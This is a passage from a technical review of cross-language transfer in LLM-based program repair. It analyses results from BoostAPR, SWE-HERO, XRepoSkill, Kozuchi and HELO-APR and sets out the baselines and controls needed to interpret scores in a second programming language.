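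However, training with a similarity reward can improve a model on other tasks. Wei and colleagues used such a reward for SWE-RL, giving −1 for a badly formatted answer and otherwise a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the patch matches the gold patch. Their model trained only on solving issues, yet it improved from 76.2% to 79.9% on a test of writing short functions and from 60.5% to 71.6% on a test of reasoning about what code does. On a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 70.9% to 73.7% when the grading ignored the format of the answer. Variety in the training data may be part of the reason, since SWE-RL's training tasks came from a pool of about 11 million pull requests, while BoostAPR's similarity experiment had only 11 projects. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same reward on both datasets.

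Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model on worked examples from the same pull requests, mixed with general coding and conversation data. They report that this version did worse than the base model on average outside the training task. That result depends on how one averages, since the simple average change across all eight scores they list is slightly positive. The fine-tuned model lost 3.0 points on short functions and 2.7 to 4.8 points on using software libraries, but gained 7.9 and 13.2 points on the two code-reasoning tests. The losses on particular skills are large enough to check for, and an average can hide them.

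#### The parts of BoostAPR that carried over

The stages of BoostAPR's training also differed in how well they transferred. Reinforcement learning with whole-patch scores provided 14.9 of the 22.9 points gained on SWE-bench Verified (65%), but only 4.3 of the 13.5 points gained on Defects4J (32%). Line-by-line credit provided 10% of the gain on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on Defects4J. A team that tested only on SWE-bench Verified might have dropped line-by-line credit and lost the largest single improvement on Defects4J.

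Giving credit to whole statements instead of blocks of edited lines also lowered the score by only 0.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, or about two tasks, but by 2.7 points on Defects4J, or more than 20 bugs. Li and colleagues point out that dividing code into statements requires a parser for each language, while a diff has lines in any language.

Their broader explanation is that fine-grained credit helps most when the test differs from the training data. One of their results conflicts with this. They split the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks by whether the training data contained similar cases with a clear error trace. Line-by-line credit added 3.6 points on the 312 tasks with such cases and 1.1 points on the other 188. If it works best on tasks that resemble the training data, its large effect on Java needs a different explanation. The 5.6-point gain itself is well supported, as it varied by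 only 0.7 points across three training runs.

#### A variant of RepairLLaMA that gained and lost

Silva and colleagues reversed the direction of difficulty by training on repairs from real Java projects and then testing on both real and planted bugs. In one variant of their system, the model receives a function with the buggy region removed and fills in the gap. The table gives the number of correct repairs before and after fine-tuning.

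| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Defects4J (488 bugs) | 83 | 102 |
| HumanEval-Java (162 bugs) | 103 | 99 |
| GitBug-Java (90 bugs) | 12 | 13 |

Silva and colleagues attribute the drop on HumanEval-Java to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns a new task. Their training data came from GitHub projects, which resemble Defects4J much more than HumanEval-Java's short programming exercises. The explanation is plausible, but a drop of four bugs is too small to establish a loss. Even if fine-tuning broke four repairs and added none, McNemar's test would give p = 0.125. The gain of 19 bugs on Defects4J is better supported, and would be significant unless the model's results before and after fine-tuning differed on more than about 90 bugs.

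When the model could also see the old lines, in a comment above the gap, fine-tuning raised the number of correct repairs from 69 to 144 on Defects4J and from 91 to 109 on HumanEval-Java. The training repairs came from the same dataset, so the apparent forgetting depended partly on the input format. The fairest baseline for this fine-tuned model is the untrained model with its own best format, which hid the old lines. Against that baseline, fine-tuning added 61 repairs on Defects4J and only six on HumanEval-Java.

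## What a good score in a second language can and cannot show

BoostAPR's model fixed more Java bugs after repair training on Python tasks alone. Researchers call this cross-language transfer, meaning improvement in a target language after training or design work in a different, source language. They also use the term for experiments that involve no model training, and a second-language score means something different in each case.

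### What moves from one language to another

Some researchers train a model's weights on certain programming languages and test the model on others. Li and colleagues did this with BoostAPR. Ludwig and colleagues trained their agent, SWE-HERO, on Python tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in other languages. *HELO-APR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on C++ repairs and tested them in Ruby and Rust.

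Other experiments apply a scaffold to a second language without changing the model. Fujitsu's Kozuchi agent takes an open model through eight phases, such as reproducing the bug and checking the patch. *Kozuchi Agent* reports results in Python and Java. SWE-Doctor's move from Python to Go is the same type of experiment.

Written advice can also transfer between languages. In *XRepoSkill*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted a set of bug-fixing rules, known as a skill, from recorded runs on Python projects and added it to the prompts of agents working in other languages.

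Each of these experiments needs a baseline score in the second language from the same model without the new weights, scaffold or rules. A high score means little without this baseline, because a strong model may fix many Java bugs anyway.

Comparing one model across several languages doesn't test transfer, because no work done in one language is carried over to another. Campos and colleagues ran 13 models on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python bugs, and a different model did best in each language. A result like that can help a team choose a model, but it can't show that work in one language improved results in another.

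### Five claims and the controls they need

A good Java score after Python training could support several claims, some much stronger than others. The table starts with the weakest.

| Claim | Control it needs | Who has the control |
|---|---|---|
| The model improved on this Java benchmark | The base model's score on the same tasks, with enough tasks or runs to rule out luck | BoostAPR |
| The gain is not confined to Python | A Java gain that remains after checks on answer format and memorised fixes | BoostAPR, in part |
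| The model learned a repair skill that does not depend on the language | The same bugs in both languages, and a copy of the model with equal training on something other than repair | Not BoostAPR, SWE-HERO or HELO-APR |
| The training would help in languages the model has barely seen | Scores before and after training in a language that is rare in the pretraining data | HELO-APR, in part |
| Python training is as good as Java training | A copy of the model with equal repair training in Java | Not BoostAPR or SWE-HERO; HELO-APR has a similar control for C++ against Ruby and Rust |

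BoostAPR's results show that the model improved on Java benchmarks. Li and colleagues tested the base and trained models on the same tasks, and the gains of 13.5 points on Defects4J and 20.5 on HumanEval-Java are far larger than the noise.

The base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, could already fix most of the HumanEval-Java bugs, so the description of Java as absent from the training data fits only the repair training. The score therefore doesn't show that the model learned to repair a language it had never seen. An evaluator can check the Qwen developers' 2024 technical report for the programming languages in the base model's training data, the amount of code in each, and the date of the newest code. If the amounts are missing, the base model's score on Java tasks is the best substitute.

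More accurately, Python repair training helped the model use Java knowledge it already had. That is still useful, since most teams want to repair code in common languages, but it provides little evidence about rare ones.

### Other explanations for BoostAPR's Java gain

#### Valid diffs

Some of the gain on Defects4J may come from learning to write valid diffs. A diff has the same layout in every language, so this skill would carry over from Python even if the model understood Java bugs no better than before.

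This could account for much of a gain. Li and colleagues don't report the share of patches that were valid diffs, so the shares here are hypothetical. If half of the base model's Defects4J patches were valid diffs, its score of 11.3% would mean that it fixed 22.6% of the bugs for which it wrote one. If training raised the valid share to 95% and changed nothing else, the score would rise to 21.5%, which would account for 10.2 of the 13.5 points BoostAPR gained.

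The control is to report the share of patches that apply and compile, before and after training.

#### General reasoning

Long training on hard Python bugs may make a model better at following code step by step, which would help with almost any programming task. In SWE-RL, training a model on GitHub issues also raised its score on mathematics problems. A resulting gain in Java would be real, but it would not show that the model had learned anything specific to repair.

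An evaluator could train one copy of the base model on Python repair and another, for equally long, on other Python tasks, such as writing functions from descriptions, and then test both on Java bugs. If the second copy improved as much as the first, the gain did not require training on repair. Li and colleagues compared BoostAPR with other training methods on the same base model, but all of those methods trained on repairs, so the comparison cannot separate repair skill from general coding practice.

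#### Memorised Java fixes

Most Defects4J fixes were public long before Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was trained, so they may have been in its training data. This could affect the gain even though the base model and the trained one had the same pretraining, because repair training can change how often a model uses what it has memorized. A model that learns to name the faulty method before it writes a patch may recall the published fix more often, and one that learns to write valid diffs can submit a fix it had already memorized.

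To test whether memorization explains the gain, it can be measured separately on old bugs and on Java bugs fixed after the model's pretraining ended. If training helps about equally on both, memorization is probably not the cause. The 2023 bugs in GitBug-Java are too old to be a safe choice for a 2024 model. Another option is to run the model before and after training on disguised copies of the old bugs, although the disguise also removes the model's ordinary familiarity with the project.

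A good score on HumanEval-Java does not rule out memorization either. Li and colleagues appear to have added new bugs to its programs, but the correct programs had been public since 2023.

### SWE-HERO on SWE-bench Multilingual

Ludwig and colleagues trained SWE-HERO on a stronger model's attempts at Python tasks, first on 300,000 attempts made without code execution and then on 13,000 made with it. They also trained a version without the first stage to measure what that stage contributed. The scores are averages over three runs.

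| Training | SWE-bench Verified (Python) | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 13,000 attempts with code execution | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| Both stages | 62.2% | 44.1% |

The first stage added 6.5 points in Python and 13.3 points in the other languages, or about 40 of the 300 tasks. This is good evidence that the Python data also helped in other languages. It is stronger evidence than a single high score, because the two versions differ only in their training.

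The results for Multilingual don't include the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so the total effect of the Python training is unknown. Even with that baseline, the gain would be hard to interpret. The untrained model did badly as an agent in Pan and colleagues' tests, often repeating the same action. Much of what an agent learns in training may be how to operate the scaffold, and the commands for searching and editing files are the same whatever language the project uses. Comparing the repair-trained model with a copy trained on other agent tasks would help control for this.

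The 44.1% is also an average over several languages, and Ludwig and colleagues don't report a score for each language. The benchmark has around forty Java tasks, so the agent could do very well or very badly on Java without changing the average much.

Ludwig and colleagues credit the transfer to the scale of the first stage. Their experiment doesn't isolate scale, because removing that stage removes both a large amount of data and a particular kind of data, attempts made without running code. When they varied the amount separately, from 4,000 to 150,000 pull requests, the score of a 14-billion-parameter version rose from 42.1% to 49.1%, but they ran that test on Python tasks.

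The kind of data may matter as much as the amount. Ludwig and colleagues tested SWE-HERO and its teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, with and without permission to run code.

| Model | Verified, no execution | Verified, with execution | Multilingual, no execution | Multilingual, with execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 59.4% | 69.6% | 44.3% | 54.7% |
| SWE-HERO | 57.7% | 62.2% | 42.2% | 44.1% |

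Without code execution, SWE-HERO nearly matched its teacher on both benchmarks. Execution added about ten points to the teacher's score on each benchmark, but only 4.5 points to SWE-HERO's in Python and 1.9 in the other languages. A plausible explanation is that SWE-HERO's skill at reading and editing code carried over well to the other languages, while its habit of testing patches, which it had practised only with Python's tools, carried over poorly. The 14-billion-parameter version scored lower on Multilingual with execution (37.5%) than without it (38.4%), though a gap of about three tasks could be chance.

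### XRepoSkill's rules from Python projects

Guo and colleagues learned their rules from public runs of one agent, mini-SWE-agent, on SWE-bench Verified. Twelve models had each attempted every task, so many tasks had both successes and failures. The method has four steps:

1. Pair a successful run with a failed run on the same task and find the first point where they meaningfully diverge.
2. Have a model propose rules from what follows, such as "run the failing test before editing any file". Each rule comes with a small program that checks whether a run obeyed it.
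3. On other runs, compare how often the agent succeeded with and without the behaviour, task by task.
4. Keep a rule only if it turns up in at least two projects, and remove names specific to either project.

For each new task, the agent's own model picks the relevant rules. Guo and colleagues tested this with three models on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and on all 113 tasks of DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks. They had not learned rules from any project in either benchmark. With the rules, the agent's average score rose from 47.8% to 53.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 33.9% to 44.2% on DeepSWE. In four repeated runs on DeepSWE with one model, the average was 58.6% with the rules and 45.6% without them, so the gain is unlikely to be luck.

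It is less clear whether the rules help outside Python. The main results by language compare XRepoSkill only with STAIR and Trace2Skill, two other ways of learning skills from the same Python runs, and not with the agent without rules. The next table gives XRepoSkill's lead on DeepSWE in successful attempts, with each of three models attempting every task once.

| Language | Tasks | Attempts | Lead over STAIR | Lead over Trace2Skill |
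|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 34 | 102 | 6 | 0 |
| Go | 34 | 102 | 2 | 4 |
| TypeScript | 35 | 105 | 22 | 11 |
| JavaScript | 5 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Rust | 5 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 113 | 339 | 33 | 17 |

About two thirds of each lead comes from TypeScript. The Rust leads of 6.7 and 13.3 points amount to only one and two attempts. The TypeScript sample in SWE-bench Pro is also small, with six tasks, and XRepoSkill trailed STAIR there by 5.6 points, or a single attempt. Guo and colleagues advise caution with these small groups.

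A lead over another skill-learning method could also arise because the other method's advice helps in Python but hurts in other languages. STAIR averaged 34.5% on DeepSWE, almost the same as the agent without rules, so the lead over STAIR is a rough substitute for the missing comparison with the plain agent in each language. By that estimate, 27 of the 33 additional successes were outside Python. But STAIR might have helped in one language and hurt in another, which an average would hide. Reporting the plain agent's score for each language would resolve this, and Guo and colleagues already had the necessary runs.

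### Kozuchi on Java

Kozuchi uses Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, without fine-tuning. It makes eight attempts at each task, each producing a patch and some tests. It then runs all the tests on every patch and submits the patch with the best results. On SWE-bench Verified, it resolved 374 of 500 tasks (74.8%). On the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, it resolved 41 of 128 (32.0%, 95% interval 24.6% to 40.5%), ranking fourth among 42 systems.

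According to *Kozuchi Agent*, the scaffold transferred to Java. The main evidence is that the share of the agent's work in each of the eight phases differed by no more than five percentage points between the two languages. This shows that the scaffold ran on Java projects and that the model followed the same routine. Finding out whether the routine helped would require running Qwen3.5-27B on the same 128 tasks with a plain scaffold. The comparison with other systems can't settle this. Kozuchi solved 27 to 38 more tasks than the systems built on Qwen2.5-72B, but Qwen3.5 is a newer model, so Kozuchi's lead may have little to do with the scaffold.

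Even in Python, the experiments isolate only two parts of the system, the repeated attempts and the use of tests to choose between patches. A single attempt solved 339 tasks on average. With eight attempts, taking the first usable patch solved 362, and using the tests to choose a patch solved 376 on the developers' own grader. No experiment removed the phases or the other parts of the scaffold to measure what they contribute.

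The 43-point drop from Python to Java is just as hard to interpret. Logstash, a tool for processing log files, accounts for 38 of the 128 Java tasks, and Kozuchi solved none of them. Every listed system failed on the same 32 of those 38. Without Logstash, Kozuchi's score would be 41 of 90, or 45.6%. Removing Logstash would raise every system's score, and an evaluator shouldn't drop a project after seeing the results without saying so. But reporting both scores shows how much one project affects the total.

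Some of the drop may also come from the build and test tools rather than from the model's Java ability or the scaffold. In the breakdown of Java failures, 25% have a label for missing test results, 9% for patches that passed in the test report but did not count on the leaderboard, and 6% for unusual test patterns. None of these labels appears among the Python failures.

### Why a low score does not prove that transfer failed

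Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair*, tested four open models on 483 bugs from Defects4J and 106 from BugsCpp, a set of bugs from real C and C++ projects. The models received the single function that contained each bug and wrote 200 patches per bug. Two of the researchers then checked by hand whether the patches that passed the tests were correct. On average, a model correctly fixed 15.1% of the Defects4J bugs and 3.5% of the BugsCpp bugs. The researchers attribute the drop to the models' limited ability to generalise across languages.

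The study's own results suggest that function length is another cause of the drop. One BugsCpp bug closely resembles bug 51 of Commons Lang in Defects4J, yet all four models failed to fix it. The C++ function is 166 lines long and the Java one 51. Most of DeepSeek-Coder's patches (76%) changed the wrong place, as one would expect if the model had trouble locating the bug in a long function. Another 20% did not compile, which weak knowledge of C++ could explain. In all six of the study's datasets, the functions that models repaired tended to be shorter than the ones they didn't, and functions of more than 100 lines were hard in every language. Comparing only functions of similar length would show how much of the drop remains.

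The size of the drop also depends on the grading.

| Average of four models | Defects4J | BugsCpp |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible (passes the tests) | 24.9% | 20.5% |
| Correct (judged by hand) | 15.1% | 3.5% |

Of the repairs that passed the tests, 60% were correct in Defects4J (Java) but only 17% in BugsCpp (C and C++), probably because the BugsCpp tests let more wrong patches through. The models would seem to handle C and C++ almost as well as Java if they were judged only by tests. A good score in a second language can therefore be an effect of weak tests, and evaluators who grade only with tests should have people read a sample of patches in each language.

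#### The same bugs in two languages

Sun and colleagues also used IntroClass, a set of students' faulty C programs, and a Java version that other researchers made by translating each program while keeping its structure. Both versions have the same 297 bugs, so function length and difficulty hardly differ between them. These are the numbers of correct repairs, with up to 30 patches per bug.

| Model | C | Java |
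|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 59 | 51 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 16 | 5 |
| StarCoder | 72 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 135 (45.5%) | 125 (42.1%) |

All four models did slightly better in C than in Java. If they were generally much weaker in C, the gap should appear here too, so this counts against language as the main cause of the BugsCpp drop. This result doesn't settle the question, because the programs solve only six small assignments and contain none of the C++ features or project-specific code found in BugsCpp.

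Sun and colleagues found a similar result for Python using 563 contest problems that had faulty submissions in both Java and Python. DeepSeek-Coder fixed 127 of the Java programs and 121 of the Python ones. This comparison is weaker than the one with translated programs because different people wrote the Java and Python programs, so the bugs differ.

None of these models was trained in one language to improve its performance in another, so the experiments do not test transfer. The translated pairs would suit such a test, because an evaluator could train a model on repairs in one language and compare its gains on both versions of the same bugs.

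#### When the benchmark punishes formatting

In the comparison by Campos and colleagues, 12 of the 13 models did worst in Python when the prompt contained only the faulty function, although Python is one of the languages with the most code available for training. The main reason was indentation. Python uses the spaces at the start of a line to mark which statements belong together, so a patch with the right code and the wrong indentation does not run. The Gemini models made far fewer of these errors and did comparatively well. Campos and colleagues recommend a formatting step before testing. Without one, a drop from Java to Python would look like a failure to transfer repair skill.

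The ranking of the languages also changes with the model. When the prompt included a failing test, OpenAI's o3-mini was best in JavaScript (51.4%) and worst in Python (35.7%), while a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek R1 was best in Python (40.1%) and worst in Java (32.8%). No language was hardest for both models, so an evaluator can't correct a cross-language score by assuming that, for example, Java tasks are always easier.

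### The transfer ratio

Someone choosing training data needs to know how Python training compares with Java training. The transfer ratio answers this:

(score after source-language training − base score) / (score after equal target-language training − base score)

All the scores come from the same benchmark in the target language. A ratio of 1 means training in the source language was as good as training in the target language, 0 means it had no effect on the score, and a negative ratio usually means it lowered the score. The ratio can exceed 1 if the source-language data is better.

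For BoostAPR on Defects4J, the numerator is 24.8 − 11.3 = 13.5 points. The denominator is unknown because Li and colleagues did not train a copy of the model on Java repairs. If equal Java training had raised the score to 31.3%, the ratio would be 13.5 / 20.0, or 0.68. If it had raised the score only to 24.8%, the ratio would be 1. Equal Java training should match the original training in number of tasks, test quality, computing and tuning effort, and its tasks must not come from Defects4J projects.

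#### Both parts in HELO-APR

Wang and colleagues report both gains for two small models, CodeLlama-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. They started with 10,000 pairs of faulty and fixed C++ programs from xCodeEval, a collection of programming-contest submissions. To get matching data in Ruby and Rust, they had a stronger model translate each fixed program and plant an equivalent bug in the translation. They dropped bugs that depend on features the target language lacks, such as pointer arithmetic, and used tests to check both the translation and the bug.

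They then tested the models on Ruby and Rust programs from xCodeEval. The published percentages correspond to 323 Ruby tasks and 173 Rust tasks. This table gives the number solved on the first attempt.

| Model and test language | Base model | After C++ training | After training in the test language only | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, Ruby | 7 | 19 | 33 | 12/26 = 0.46 |
| CodeLlama, Rust | 2 | 4 | 14 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
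| DeepSeek-Coder, Ruby | 80 | 90 | 118 | 10/38 = 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, Rust | 65 | 74 | 78 | 9/13 = 0.69 |

C++ training helped in every case, and training in the test language helped more. The ratios are unreliable, though. The 0.17 comes from two additional tasks, and two more would have doubled it.

The amounts of training data may also have been unequal. The Ruby and Rust sets come from translating the same 10,000 C++ pairs, at most once each, and the checks removed some of the translations. If the models had fewer examples in the test language, an equal number would probably have raised the denominator and lowered the ratio.

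When DeepSeek-Coder was allowed five attempts per task, C++ training hurt its results on Ruby. The base model solved 141 tasks, the C++-trained version 118 and the Ruby-trained version 155, so the ratio of the gain from C++ training to the gain from Ruby training is −23/14, or −1.6. C++ training improved the first attempt but lowered the chance of succeeding within five, perhaps because the trained model's answers varied less. On Rust, also with five attempts, the base model solved 95 tasks, the C++-trained version 90 and the Rust-trained version 93. Both kinds of training did harm, yet the ratio is −5/−2, or 2.5, which makes C++ training look better than Rust training. Evaluators should therefore always publish all three scores, and leave out the ratio when the gain from target-language training is negative or small enough to be chance.

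The quality of the target-language data matters just as much. When Wang and colleagues skipped the tests that checked the translated Ruby programs, DeepSeek-Coder solved 15 tasks after Ruby training, compared with 80 with no training. A carelessly prepared Java version of BoostAPR's training could likewise make Python training look better than it is.

#### Languages the model barely knows

Wang and colleagues describe Ruby and Rust as low-resource languages because little verified repair data exists for them, but a model may still have seen plenty of code in these languages. Before any repair training, 74.6% of DeepSeek-Coder's first Rust answers compiled, and it solved more than a third of the tasks. Only 28.3% of CodeLlama's compiled, and it solved two tasks. CodeLlama in Rust is the closest of the four cases to a model working in a language it barely knows, and C++ repair training had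 almost no effect there. One weak model proves little, but this result is evidence against the idea that repair training in a familiar language will be enough.

Training in one language can also make a model answer in that language when the task is in another. After C++ training, 31.6% of CodeLlama's first answers to the Ruby tasks were valid C++, and the share that was valid Ruby fell from 71.2% to 61.3%. Yet the model solved 12 more Ruby tasks than before. It had evidently learned something useful about repair while losing some control over which language to write. A test score alone would show only the net effect of these two changes. The share of answers that compile in the target language is also easy to measure.

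Source-language data can also supplement target-language training. The full HELO-APR method trains on C++ repairs, then on Ruby or Rust bugs shown next to the matching C++ repair, and finally on Ruby or Rust alone. DeepSeek-Coder trained this way solved 135 Ruby tasks and 96 Rust tasks, compared with 118 and 78 after target-language training alone. Without the middle stage, it solved 121 and 86, so most of the gain depended on showing the model both languages together.

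Wang and colleagues also tried their models on 1,000 real Ruby bugs from GitHub projects, but they measured only how closely the patches resembled the developers' fixes. DeepSeek-Coder's BLEU score rose from 58.1 to 73.9. However, a patch that resembles the right fix can still fail, and HELO-APR tests functional repair only on contest programs.

### An experiment with the missing controls

A stronger test of BoostAPR's transfer would use four copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. One gets no additional training, one trains on Python repairs, one trains on an equally large set of Java repairs, and one trains for the same length of time on Python tasks other than repair. All four would then attempt Defects4J, a set of Java bugs newer than the model, and a set of bugs that exists in both Python and Java.

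Several comparisons then become possible:

- If the copy trained on Python repairs beats the one trained on other Python tasks, general practice does not explain the whole gain.
- If its gain over the untrained copy is about the same on both versions of the paired bugs, what it learned does not depend much on the language.
- If the gain also holds on the new Java bugs, memory of old fixes is an unlikely cause.
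- The copy trained on Java repairs supplies the denominator of the transfer ratio.

Some benchmarks can detect smaller differences than others. On Defects4J, a five-point lead for Java training would be about 42 bugs, which is statistically significant if the two copies disagree on fewer than about 460 of the 835 bugs. QuixBugs has 40 paired bugs, too few for most comparisons, especially since BoostAPR's base model already fixed 36 of them in Java. HumanEvalFix has 164 exercises in both languages, though models may have memorized the original programs.

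Training three more copies is expensive, but some of the controls need no training. Anyone with the saved patches from the existing runs can count how many applied, how many compiled and how many were in the right language, before and after the Python training. These counts would show how much of the 13.5-point gain on Defects4J could come from better diffs.
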